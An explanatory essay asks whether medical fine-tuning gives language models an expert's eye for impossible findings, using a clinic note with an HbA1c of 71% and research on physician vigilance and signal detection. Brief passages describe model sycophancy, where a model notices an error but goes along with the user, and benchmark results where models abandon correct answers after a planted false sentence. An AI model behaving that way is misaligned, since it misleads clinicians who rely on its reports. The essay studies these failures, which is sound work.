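# Does domain fine-tuning give AI models an expert's eye for what is wrong, or only an expert's vocabulary?

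## What is the difference between sounding like an expert and being vigilant like one?

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a general language model on material from one field, such as medicine. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes language models as learning from large volumes of text to predict the next word. Developers have used domain fine-tuning to produce models that write like physicians and often score well on medical exams. Experienced physicians also often notice when a finding cannot be right. It is less clear that models learn this ability along with the vocabulary. A short clinic note shows how a model can have the vocabulary without the ability.

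> Woman, 58, type 2 diabetes, routine review. Feels well. Weight 81 kg, height 165 cm. HbA1c 71%. Continue metformin, repeat bloods in three months.

HbA1c is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries sugar, and doctors use it to estimate average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Values of 7% or 9% are common in diabetes, but nobody has a value of 71%. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, a study of patient records from the University of Florida's health system, accepted only values between 2.5% and 25% as plausible.

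Suppose a doctor asks a model to shorten a patient note for a colleague, and the note gives the HbA1c as 71%. The model might reply: "58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, clinically well. HbA1c markedly elevated at 71%, consistent with poor glycaemic control. Continue metformin, recheck in three months." A physician could have written every phrase, and the reply even interprets the number. The model might instead reply: "An HbA1c of 71% is not possible. Is it 7.1%, or 71 mmol/mol?" This reply is blunter and much more useful. Many European laboratories report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, and 71 on that scale is about 8.6%. At 7.1% the patient is near the usual target and the plan can stand, while at 8.6% many doctors would consider changing the treatment.

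### The terms

Developers make a specialised model by further training a general one, called the base model. They have three main methods, which they often combine. Continued pretraining keeps training the model to predict the next word, but on text from the one field. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

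A fair test of what this training adds must compare a specialised model with the base model it came from. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was built from Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size. The review *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* lists scores of 61.5 for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 51.5 for Llama 3.1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The label "medical language model" doesn't reliably identify specialised models. *Critique of impure reason*, another review, applies it to any model with a core part in medical work, including general-purpose ones.

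An implausible finding is a statement, value or image feature that conflicts with what is known about the patient, the body or the world. A planted error is a mistake that researchers insert into a text or image to see whether anyone notices. Detection is unprompted when the error is found during some other task, such as summarising, and prompted when it is found after a request to look for mistakes. A false premise is an untrue assumption inside a question or request, such as asking how to treat the severe hyperglycaemia behind an HbA1c of 71%.

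### Improbable and impossible

The HbA1c in the note is outside the range that any patient could have. Other findings are ordinary individually but impossible in combination. *Rare Diseases in Hospital Information Systems*, which sets out a method for checking hospital data, calls the first a matter of range plausibility and the second a matter of semantic plausibility.

Röchner and Rothlauf (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, studied contradictory combinations in a German cancer registry. In their illustration, prostate cancer in a man is probable, breast cancer in a man is improbable but plausible because it does happen, and prostate cancer in a woman is impossible. The last classification depends on the sex field recording anatomy. A transgender woman whom the registry lists as female can have prostate cancer, which is a good reason to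 query such a record before correcting it.

Rarity alone does not distinguish an improbable record from an impossible one. Röchner and Rothlauf ran two programs that rank records by how unusual they are. One of them, FindFPOF, scores a record by how often its values and combinations of values occur in the dataset. In a toy example with three records, scored only on single values, the man with prostate cancer scores 1/3, while the man with breast cancer and the woman with prostate cancer both score 1/4. A reader needs to know some anatomy to see that the man with breast cancer is improbable and the woman with prostate cancer is impossible.

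The programs were still somewhat useful on the 21,104 real records. Specialists reviewed the 300 records that each program ranked as most unusual and judged 28% of them implausible, compared with 8% of 300 records drawn at random. The other 72% were unusual but plausible. A model that flagged every rare record would delay treatment for a man with breast cancer, for example, while someone confirmed that his sex was recorded correctly.

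The specialists were limited too, because they could judge whether a record made medical sense but not whether it was true. If the clinic had typed 7.1% for a patient whose real value was 9.1%, no reader could have caught the error from the note alone.

### Noticing, reporting and acting

For the clinic note, vigilance means noticing an implausible finding without being told to look for one, and saying so. In practice, it also has to affect what is done next, so it can fail in three ways: the finding may go unnoticed, be noticed but not reported, or be reported but not acted on.

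Noticing fails when the conflict never registers. In people, this can happen through inattentional blindness, where they miss something conspicuous because their attention is on another task. In a model, it would mean that nothing in its processing distinguishes 71% from 7.1%.

Reporting fails when the model detects the conflict but leaves it out of the reply. The doctor's request for a summary makes this more likely, because a summary ordinarily repeats what the note contains. So does sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy.

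A model fails to act on a problem when it mentions that 71% looks odd but then passes on the treatment plan as if the value were correct. It can also act too confidently. If it changes 71% to 7.1% without saying so, and the laboratory meant 71 mmol/mol, the value is still wrong and the error is harder to notice.

A model that misses a problem and a model that notices it but doesn't report it can both produce the same tidy summary with 71% in it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in tests of whether a model knows when to act. On a benchmark about when to call an outside tool, two small models had almost equal balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases that call for the tool and on cases that do not), at 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, often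 when it should not have. The two models need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from their scores. The paper's own test questions are about everyday physics, such as whether to run a humidifier in a dangerously wet room, so its method carries over to medicine more than its numbers do.

Psychologists use the word "vigilance" in an older and narrower sense. In 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements of its hand, in sessions of more than two hours (*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*). They detected fewer of these movements after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore performance,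 but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, whereas the reader of a clinic note has other work to do and no list of targets. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* adopts a definition closer to the clinical case: awareness of "relevant, unpredictable changes", whether or not any occur. Stamina on a dull task is a different ability, and a good score for it would be little evidence that a reader would notice the HbA1c.

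### Why exam scores leave this out

Most claims that a model has reached expert level in medicine rest on multiple-choice exams. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) sets out how to write the questions. The case description should include all the relevant facts and should not be "tricky", and one answer must be best. Patients should ideally tell the truth. Writers should avoid saying, for example, that a patient "claims" to drink one beer a night, because the candidate would then have to judge whether to believe it.

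These rules make sense for testing knowledge, but they remove nearly everything that a vigilant expert would need to catch. Reviewers should reject a case with an HbA1c of 71%. If one got through, none of the options would be "this number is wrong", and a candidate who objected would get no credit. The exam therefore doesn't test whether candidates notice or report errors. It tests how they act a little better, since many questions ask for the most appropriate next step, but the examiners have already vouched for the facts on which the candidate acts. NBME points out that real patients often have red herrings among their findings.

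Several groups have altered exam questions to test abilities that the originals don't measure. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models with expert-level accuracy had trouble recognising questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Newer models have narrowed the gap between answering questions and recognising when there is no correct answer, but it is still wide. In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis with the same 1,373 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% overall, against 56.4% for the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of the questions whose correct answer was missing from the options, against 19.1% for GPT-4.1 nano, and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones, against 25.9%.

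Exam scores are also an unreliable guide to which model will resist a false statement. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to exam-type questions, and mean accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the clean questions, 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 started slightly lower, at 81.3%, and abandoned 36.1%. The test measures only whether a model keeps its correct answer, so a model could do well without ever mentioning that the added sentence was false.

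### Counting hits and false alarms

A test of vigilance needs sound notes as well as faulty ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty notes the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound notes it flags. Neither means much alone, since a model that flags every note has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine them. It treats the observer as weighing some amount of evidence in each case and saying "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the hit rate mixes two things: how well the observer separates faulty cases from sound ones, and how ready the observer is to say yes. Two formulas pull them apart:

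d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Since 90% of the area lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, z(90%) is 1.28, and by symmetry z(10%) is −1.28. The first measure, d′ or d-prime, is 0 for an observer who cannot tell faulty from sound, and grows as the two become easier to separate. The second, c, is the criterion, which is negative for an observer who tends to flag and positive for one who tends not to.

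Take two imaginary models that read the same notes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 10% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 0.84 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| c | −1.06 | 0.51 |

Model A catches more faulty notes than Model B only because it flags nearly every note, including sound ones. Its d′ is 0.44, so if its developers adjusted it to flag only 10% of sound notes, as Model B does, it would catch 20% of the faulty ones, compared with Model B's 60%.

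Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the observer's readiness to say yes only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case, and that yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether it does. The calculation also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in a small test, for instance when a model flags none of 50 sound notes. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound notes, before calculating the rates.

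Even a model with a good d′ can raise mostly false alarms, because most notes are sound. Suppose 2% of notes are faulty, the share Röchner and Rothlauf's specialists found among randomly drawn breast cancer records. Out of 1,000 notes, Model B flags 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 11% of its flags are correct, so a doctor would deal with about eight needless queries for every real error it catches. About 2% of Model A's flags are correct, which is hardly better than picking notes at random.

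This gets worse as errors become rarer. In a test set where researchers have made half the notes faulty, 86% of Model B's flags would be right. In the Florida records, only about 0.02% of HbA1c values were implausible, so roughly one flag in 830 would be right if Model B kept the same hit and false-alarm rates.

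## How do experienced physicians notice that something does not fit?

Research on medical expertise suggests that doctors come to notice a poor fit through four steps. With experience, they learn a pattern for each disease. The pattern leads them to expect certain findings in a patient, a finding that doesn't match surprises them, and the surprise makes them slow down and check. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately and with small groups of doctors, so the evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence that one leads to the next.

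### Illness scripts

Psychologists call the stored pattern an illness script. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* divides it into three parts: the enabling conditions (what makes the disease more or less likely in a given person), the fault (what goes wrong in the body), and the consequences (the signs and symptoms). A few cues can bring a whole script to mind. In an example from *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, a young woman clutches the left side of her head and says her headache started slowly, and the doctor immediately thinks of migraine. The doctor then expects some findings and not others, just as a doctor with a good script for type 2 diabetes would not expect an HbA1c of 71%.

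Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe how scripts form. Students begin with chains of cause and effect. When asked to explain a case of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that began with contaminated syringes, students reasoned through every link from the syringes to the symptoms, while experts used the word "sepsis" in place of most of the chain. As doctors see more patients, they reorganise this compressed knowledge around who gets the disease and how it looks, and add memories of individual patients.

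Researchers in the 1970s looked for a superior method of reasoning that they could teach to students, but found that experts and students used the same method. Both formed a few hypotheses early and then tested them, though the experts' hypotheses were better. A doctor's performance on one case also didn't predict performance on another, even within one specialty. If noticing depends on scripts in the same way, physicians are probably vigilant only about the diseases and patients they know well.

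### Why trainees remember more than experts

In many fields, experts remember more about a new problem than novices do. *Expertise and the interpretation of computerised physiological data* (Alberdi, Becher and colleagues, 2001) reviews earlier work and explains that medicine is a partial exception. In a typical experiment, people read a short description of a patient, then write down what they remember and give a diagnosis. People with intermediate experience often remember more than both beginners and experts, which researchers call the intermediate effect. The experts still make more accurate diagnoses.

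The usual explanation is that trainees do not yet have the script. They have to work out from physiology why each symptom is there, and they remember the details because of this effort. An expert recognises the disease from a few features and needs few of the other details.

A trainee's account of a case can therefore be fuller than an expert's and closer to the original, with more about mechanisms, and still lead to a worse diagnosis. The amount of correct medical detail is thus a poor guide to judgement, and specialised vocabulary may not be much better. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* classed a person's search of an X-ray as purposeful if their commentary contained specialised vocabulary or certain other marks of expert talk. By this standard, 65% of experts' searches were purposeful, against 9% of novices'. After adjustment for expertise,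 purposeful searches had 1.82 times the odds of ending in an accurate judgement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 15.6. The study was far too small to show whether expert talk was associated with accuracy.

The recall experiments did not measure how well physicians notice errors, and the intermediate effect could even mean that experts miss more of them. An expert who needs only a few details to reach a diagnosis may skip the one that is wrong, while a trainee who works through every value might notice that the HbA1c is off.

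### Surprise, and how people explain it away

*Novelty or Surprise?* describes surprise as the result of a mismatch between what someone expects and what they observe. The same patient can therefore surprise one observer but not another.

In one neonatal intensive care unit, an experienced nurse was walking past an incubator when the baby's colour caught her eye. The skin was mottled and the belly slightly rounded. She checked the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and saw that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She thought the baby was getting sick and fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered tests for infection. The baby was in the care of a trainee she was instructing, who had also noticed the temperature falling over four readings but thought the baby was cold and had turned up the heat in the incubator.

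Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) studied "problem detection", the point at which people first become concerned that events are going wrong. They selected 52 incidents from earlier research and added interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They give expertise a central role in their account. Stories people tell afterwards are a good source of ideas about how experts notice problems, but they can't show how often experts miss them.

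Sometimes an expert doubts a measurement because it does not fit the patient's symptoms. Another neonatal nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky, all of which suggested low blood sugar. A test strip showed a level between 45 and 90 milligrams per decilitre, which was acceptable. She repeated the test several times, wondered whether she was doing it wrong, and then asked the laboratory to measure it. The result was 25, which is dangerously low.

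This nurse was right, but a nurse who kept rejecting a healthy baby's normal results would have behaved in much the same way. To study how expectations mislead doctors, Paul Feltovich and colleagues gave paediatric cardiologists a "garden path" case, in which the early findings point to the wrong diagnosis. They called the arguments people use to explain away conflicting findings "knowledge shields". Experts may be especially good at explaining findings away, since they know more possible explanations.

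Psychologists disagree about whether surprise reflects a failed prediction or the effort needed to explain an anomaly, two accounts contrasted in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*. On the second account, a ready explanation can prevent surprise. "Poor glycaemic control" is a ready explanation for any high HbA1c, and a reader who accepts it may never ask whether a value of 71% is possible.

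### Senior and junior doctors reading the same monitors

Alberdi and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the HbA1c problem, in an Edinburgh neonatal unit where monitors often produce artefacts, readings that do not reflect the baby's real state. Five senior doctors and five junior doctors with less than six months' experience in neonatal intensive care thought aloud while viewing 14 two-hour recordings of measurements such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. Twelve recordings contained a main event, such as a blocked breathing tube. A specialist had also listed the other noteworthy patterns and, where possible, their causes.

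| | Senior doctors | Junior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Main events identified | 69% | 65% |
| Other noteworthy patterns noticed | 68% | 54% |
| Causes that matched the specialist's | 56% | 28% |

The difference on main events was not statistically significant, so an exam on the main event alone would hardly have separated the two groups. The other two differences were significant. The senior doctors also mentioned artefacts about seven times as often. They talked more in general, but artefacts also made up a larger share of their remarks.

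The senior doctors seemed to reason in much the same way as the junior doctors. Alberdi and colleagues sorted the doctors' remarks into ten types, such as describing a change or proposing a cause, and the two groups used them in nearly the same proportions. The researchers attributed the differences between the groups mainly to knowledge, including knowledge of the monitoring system.

The experiment is limited as evidence about vigilance because the researchers had asked the doctors to point out abnormalities and artefacts. They also counted matches with the specialist's list but reported no false-alarm rate, so some of the seniors' advantage could come from being more willing to comment.

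### What radiologists see at a glance

Experienced physicians notice some problems too quickly to be checking for them deliberately. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for only 200 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the image. The radiologists still classified about 70% of the X-rays correctly, compared with nearly all when they had unlimited time.

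In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 specialist breast readers 200 mammograms for half a second each. The readers rated every image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). The researchers then calculated the area under the curve. This is the chance that a random image from a woman with a cancer diagnosis gets a higher rating than one from a woman without one, and it would be 0.5 if the readers were guessing.

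The median reader scored 0.81 on mammograms with a visible cancer and about 0.65 on images of the healthy breast opposite a cancer. The score was about the same on earlier mammograms that doctors had passed as normal but that showed signs of cancer in hindsight. It fell to 0.555 on earlier mammograms with no visible sign. That is a very weak signal, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5.

The radiologists seem to respond partly to the texture of the whole breast. In related experiments that Wu and Wolfe review, radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones at better than chance after a brief look, but they located the abnormality no better than chance. In Kundel and Nodine's account, by contrast, a quick impression of the whole image guides the eyes towards the target. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests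 that both kinds of signal probably exist.

The ability depends on training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people with no training did no better than chance, even with unlimited time. It is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, and only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings enough to meet the minimum standard. Agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

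These radiologists all knew they were judging mammograms. Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, tested something closer to unprompted detection. They asked 26 radiologists and 26 people without radiology experience to press a key whenever a faint grey dot appeared. Just before the dot, a chest X-ray with a small lung nodule on one side flashed up for 200 milliseconds. The nodule did not predict where the dot would appear. The radiologists still responded faster when the dot appeared on the same side as the nodule, and the effect reversed when the X-rays were upside down.

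Their attention had gone to the nodule while they were doing something else. The experiment doesn't show that they would have reported it. Radiologists also look for nodules every day, so the result is weak evidence about findings that nobody has taught them to expect. Even experts are prone to inattentional blindness for those.

### Slowing down

The surgeon Carol-anne Moulton studied what happens after something has caught an expert's attention. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* summarises her argument that automatic habits let an experienced surgeon perform a standard operation while listening to music or chatting with the team, but are not enough when the patient's anatomy turns out to be abnormal. Moulton considers the ability to switch from automatic to effortful thinking at the right moment a hallmark of medical expertise. In the operating theatre, she and her colleagues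 saw surgeons stop, remove distractions, focus more intently or make finer adjustments to what they were doing.

In *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations*, Groenier, Christoph and colleagues (2020) looked for the same slowing down in five radiologists, four of them still in training. They found it in 13 of 41 consultations. The triggers were unexpected statements from patients or puzzling images, never anything the radiologist had planned for.

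A radiologist examining a woman of about 60 with pain in her thumb joint saw many small, inflamed blood vessels on the screen and remembered that she already had two artificial hips, which is unusual at that age. Together these findings pointed to a rheumatic disease that the radiologist had not been considering. In another consultation, a man came in about a worn shoulder and the image showed a completely torn muscle. The resident thought this was unlikely and reviewed the man's history and pain before accepting it. When radiologists could not explain an image at all, they usually ended without a diagnosis and often sent the patient for more tests.

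Groenier and colleagues counted only moments of slowing down that the observer saw and the radiologist then confirmed. They did not measure how often a radiologist should have slowed down but carried on, which is the failure that matters most for vigilance.

### Fast recognition or deliberate checking?

The accounts differ most on whether noticing is fast recognition or deliberate checking. The experiments with brief images favour recognition, since the radiologists had no time for anything else. The senior doctors in Alberdi's study seemed more deliberate. They revised their hypotheses more often, expressed more uncertainty, and often asked to change the display to see a pattern better.

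Moulton's account includes both, but it leaves open what prompts the switch. If a doctor slows down because something looks wrong, the doctor must already have noticed something. Groenier and colleagues point out that Moulton allows for this, since she thinks slowing down may begin without a conscious decision.

Both are probably right, but for different findings. A mottled baby or an HbA1c of 71% can look wrong immediately to someone who has seen enough babies or blood tests. Doctors notice other conflicts only when they put two facts together, as with the thumb and the hips. They also often need physiology to tell an impossible finding from an unusual one. Experts keep that knowledge even when they no longer mention it, and Alberdi's senior doctors pointed out relationships between measurements more than twice as often as the juniors did.

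Researchers disagree about what causes diagnostic mistakes, and this affects how medical schools try to prevent them. Some blame mental shortcuts and want to teach doctors to recognise their own biases, while others blame gaps in knowledge and want to teach more about diseases. Schmidt and Mamede take the second view, and the evidence they review mostly supports it. Courses on reasoning and bias had little or no effect on diagnostic performance. In a study that Mamede led, teaching doctors the features that separate similar-looking diseases made them better at resisting bias.

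### How the skill develops

Doctors need to see many normal cases, because they can't recognise what is abnormal without knowing how much normal patients vary. Carrigan and colleagues describe radiologists as comparing each image with a mental template of a normal one. People in the think-aloud study were also less sure when they judged a case normal, attaching "probably" to 80% of their "normal" verdicts and 59% of their "abnormal" ones. This evidence is indirect, since neither study tested whether seeing more normal cases improves detection.

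There is better evidence that practising on varied abnormal cases helps. Schmidt and Mamede describe an experiment in which students learned to read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Students who practised on a mixture of diagnoses did better on new recordings than those who practised on one diagnosis at a time. Mixed practice forces students to learn what distinguishes similar cases. The cases doctors see in ordinary practice also depend on where they work, so a doctor who trained where a disease is rare may have no script for it.

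Doctors learn less from experience when they never find out how a case turned out. A doctor who accepts an HbA1c of 71% may never hear that it was wrong, and will then be no more likely to catch a similar error next time. Trials of feedback as a remedy have had mixed results.

Doctors also need to hear about their false alarms. In *Don't overthink it*, a study of people checking simple diagrams of business processes, experts reported more non-existent anomalies than novices did. A doctor who hears only about missed errors has reason to query more findings but does not learn which queries were unnecessary.

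## When do physicians miss what should be obvious?

Physicians mostly miss conspicuous things when their task has drawn their attention elsewhere. Experience helps when it has taught them to expect that kind of problem, but otherwise it seems to help little, and it sometimes makes them more likely to miss the problem. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put something odd into a scan, a video or a written report and counted how many people mentioned it.

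### Gorillas in medical images

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, which comes from outside medicine, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball. A person in a gorilla suit walks through the scene, and about half the viewers don't notice.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment in which the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues adapted the idea for radiology. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

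None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task saw the gorilla either. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers for *Inattentional blindness in medicine* and think that too few people noticed the gorilla to show whether expertise helped. They also describe an online survey in which 699 anaesthesiologists and residents (doctors in specialist training) worked through five surgical cases. The chest X-ray in the last case had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart, and 34 people (4.9%) reported it. Among the anaesthesiologists, the rate was 5.4% for those with up to five years' experience and 2.7% for those with 16 years or more, but the second figure represents two people.

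Radiologists aren't trained to look for a gorilla in a scan, and one wouldn't harm the patient, so Williams and colleagues tested whether radiologists miss findings that matter medically. They had 50 radiologists search seven chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who reported them. The mass lay outside the chest wall, and the radiologists were looking for nodules inside it. Williams told the University of Utah that many of them seemed surprised to learn they had missed something, which suggests that they had not noticed it, rather than noticed it and left it out.

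Hults and colleagues doubt that all these failures are inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires the object to be completely unexpected. Radiologists know that a breast mass may occasionally turn up, and anyone who spots one oddity may start looking for others. The distinction could affect who should do the job. Tests of memory and attention predict how well people divide their attention between things they know about, but across 38 articles they hardly predicted who would notice something truly unexpected. A hospital therefore probably couldn't select staff for that ability.

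### An eye examination in the wrong report

*Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that most resembles reading the clinic note with an HbA1c of 71%. The researchers gave 90 physicians, none of them radiologists, four written radiology reports with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and suggest a next step.

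The researchers had inserted a stray sentence into one report, between two remarks about the patient's bones. For 46 physicians, it was "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." Doctors often write this after examining a patient's eyes, but a scan cannot show whether pupils react to light. The other 44 got a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning them not to blink.

Ten of the 46 physicians (22%) marked or mentioned the eye examination, and 33 of the 44 (75%) marked or mentioned the television quotation. Kates and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each sentence stood out. An HbA1c of 71% is more like the eye examination because it appears where a blood result belongs and looks like one.

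Some physicians may have noticed the eye examination and decided that a normal finding in the wrong place wasn't worth writing down. Kates and colleagues accept that they may therefore have undercounted the physicians who noticed it. In their pilot, people who knew to look for an inserted sentence found it easily.

Faculty physicians detected the inserted text more often than residents (61% versus 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 28 faculty members, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The figures also combine the two inserted sentences, so they don't show whether experience helped with the eye examination.

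Few of those who noticed did anything about it. Only one physician planned to contact the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

### When experience helps and when it hurts

Experience could make physicians better or worse at noticing what should be obvious. An expert finds the main task easier and may have attention to spare, but has also learned which parts of an image or a case to ignore.

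Robson and Tangen (2023) tested both possibilities with fingerprint analysts in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They asked 40 analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched. The last pair contained an image of a gorilla. Half of each group was shown a small gorilla near the edge of the print, and the other half was shown one that filled most of the print and was blended in to look like thickened ridges. Ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, and analysts learn to disregard this.

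The table shows the share of people who noticed the unexpected item in their work and in other studies that Hults and colleagues describe.

| Unexpected item | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 42% of police trainees | 67% of police officers |
| Disconnected oxygen in a video of a cardiac arrest | 20% of people with basic or no resuscitation training | 30% of experts |
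| Patient's head moving in a video of an operation | 83% of medical students | 42% of anaesthesiologists |
| Leaking catheter in the same video | 39% of medical students | 23% of anaesthesiologists |
| Small gorilla in a fingerprint | 20% of novices | 30% of analysts |
| Large gorilla in a fingerprint | 45% of novices | 10% of analysts |

Experience seems to help people notice what their job teaches them to watch for, such as guns for police officers. The anaesthesiologists watching the operation had a list of normal heart and breathing values and were probably concentrating on those. The students may have had less idea of what mattered and looked at everything.

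The fingerprint result is suggestive but fragile. The analysts judged 93% of pairs correctly, against 69% for novices, and they spent about twice as long on the pair with the gorilla, so they weren't careless. But only 20 people in each group were shown the large gorilla, and the novices were about 20 years younger. Robson and Tangen also counted anyone who could describe the gorilla after follow-up questions as having noticed it. When they counted only people who mentioned it during the task, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

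Experienced physicians have a clearer advantage when an error is apparent only from several facts together. In *Recovery at the edge of error*, Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011) found that senior critical-care physicians were better than residents at detecting errors that required them to combine several elements of a case, while the errors residents detected were more often procedural. But when physicians worked through two intensive-care cases with planted errors in a laboratory, no experienced physician detected more than half of the errors.

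### A narrow task

Giving people something to count can make them miss more. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Of those who were just watching, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who were counting the movements of two instruments. About 90% of each group noticed the suture, so counting mainly made them miss what was away from the centre.

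A display that helps with the main task can have a similar effect. In another experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 noticed at least one of these. With a display that outlined important structures over the picture, people steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either.

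In the same experiment, the count depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, four of the 32 said yes. When they asked specifically about the screw and the nerve, 13 reported seeing at least one. Some may have been agreeing with a leading question, but others had probably seen the object and not thought it worth mentioning.

Hospitals expect radiologists to report incidental findings, meaning problems unrelated to the reason for the scan. This partly protects against what they might miss when their task is narrow. Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists are trained to report these findings and may have specific search strategies for them. They rarely find them by chance. The training adds to the list of problems they look for, but it doesn't prepare them for a problem that isn't on it. Reporting incidental findings can also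 lead to worry and unnecessary care, because many of them need no treatment.

### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists who find one abnormality often miss the next, an error they call "satisfaction of search". Brady describes a CT scan on which the radiologist reported cancer that had spread to the lungs and lymph nodes but missed the visible cancer in the pancreas.

Brady also reproduces Kim and Mansfield's classification of 1,269 errors that radiologists at a US Army medical centre reviewed over eight years. In 22% of them, the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking. Another 7% involved something outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series, and 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report. The largest category, at 42%, was abnormalities that were visible but not reported, which doesn't explain why they were missed. Staff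 had picked these cases for discussion, so the percentages may not match those in everyday work. The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, and an abnormality looks more obvious to someone who knows it is there.

Doctors outside radiology also seem to stop searching too soon. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two assessors reviewed simulated emergencies managed by doctors in their first year after graduating. They judged that the doctors stopped searching too soon in 90% of the emergencies and settled on a diagnosis before confirming it in 79%. These figures depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, since they had to infer what the doctors were thinking.

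### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

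Breast screening is harder still because cancer is so rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity matters in real clinics. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary screening than in this second reading.

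The extra misses may come from a higher criterion for reporting a target (c) rather than a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Raising the criterion would be a reasonable response when targets are rare, because it also reduces false alarms.

Impossible laboratory values can be much rarer than cancers on screening mammograms, as they were in the Florida records. Doctors are therefore likely to catch a larger share of errors in an experiment where half the notes are faulty than they do in the clinic.

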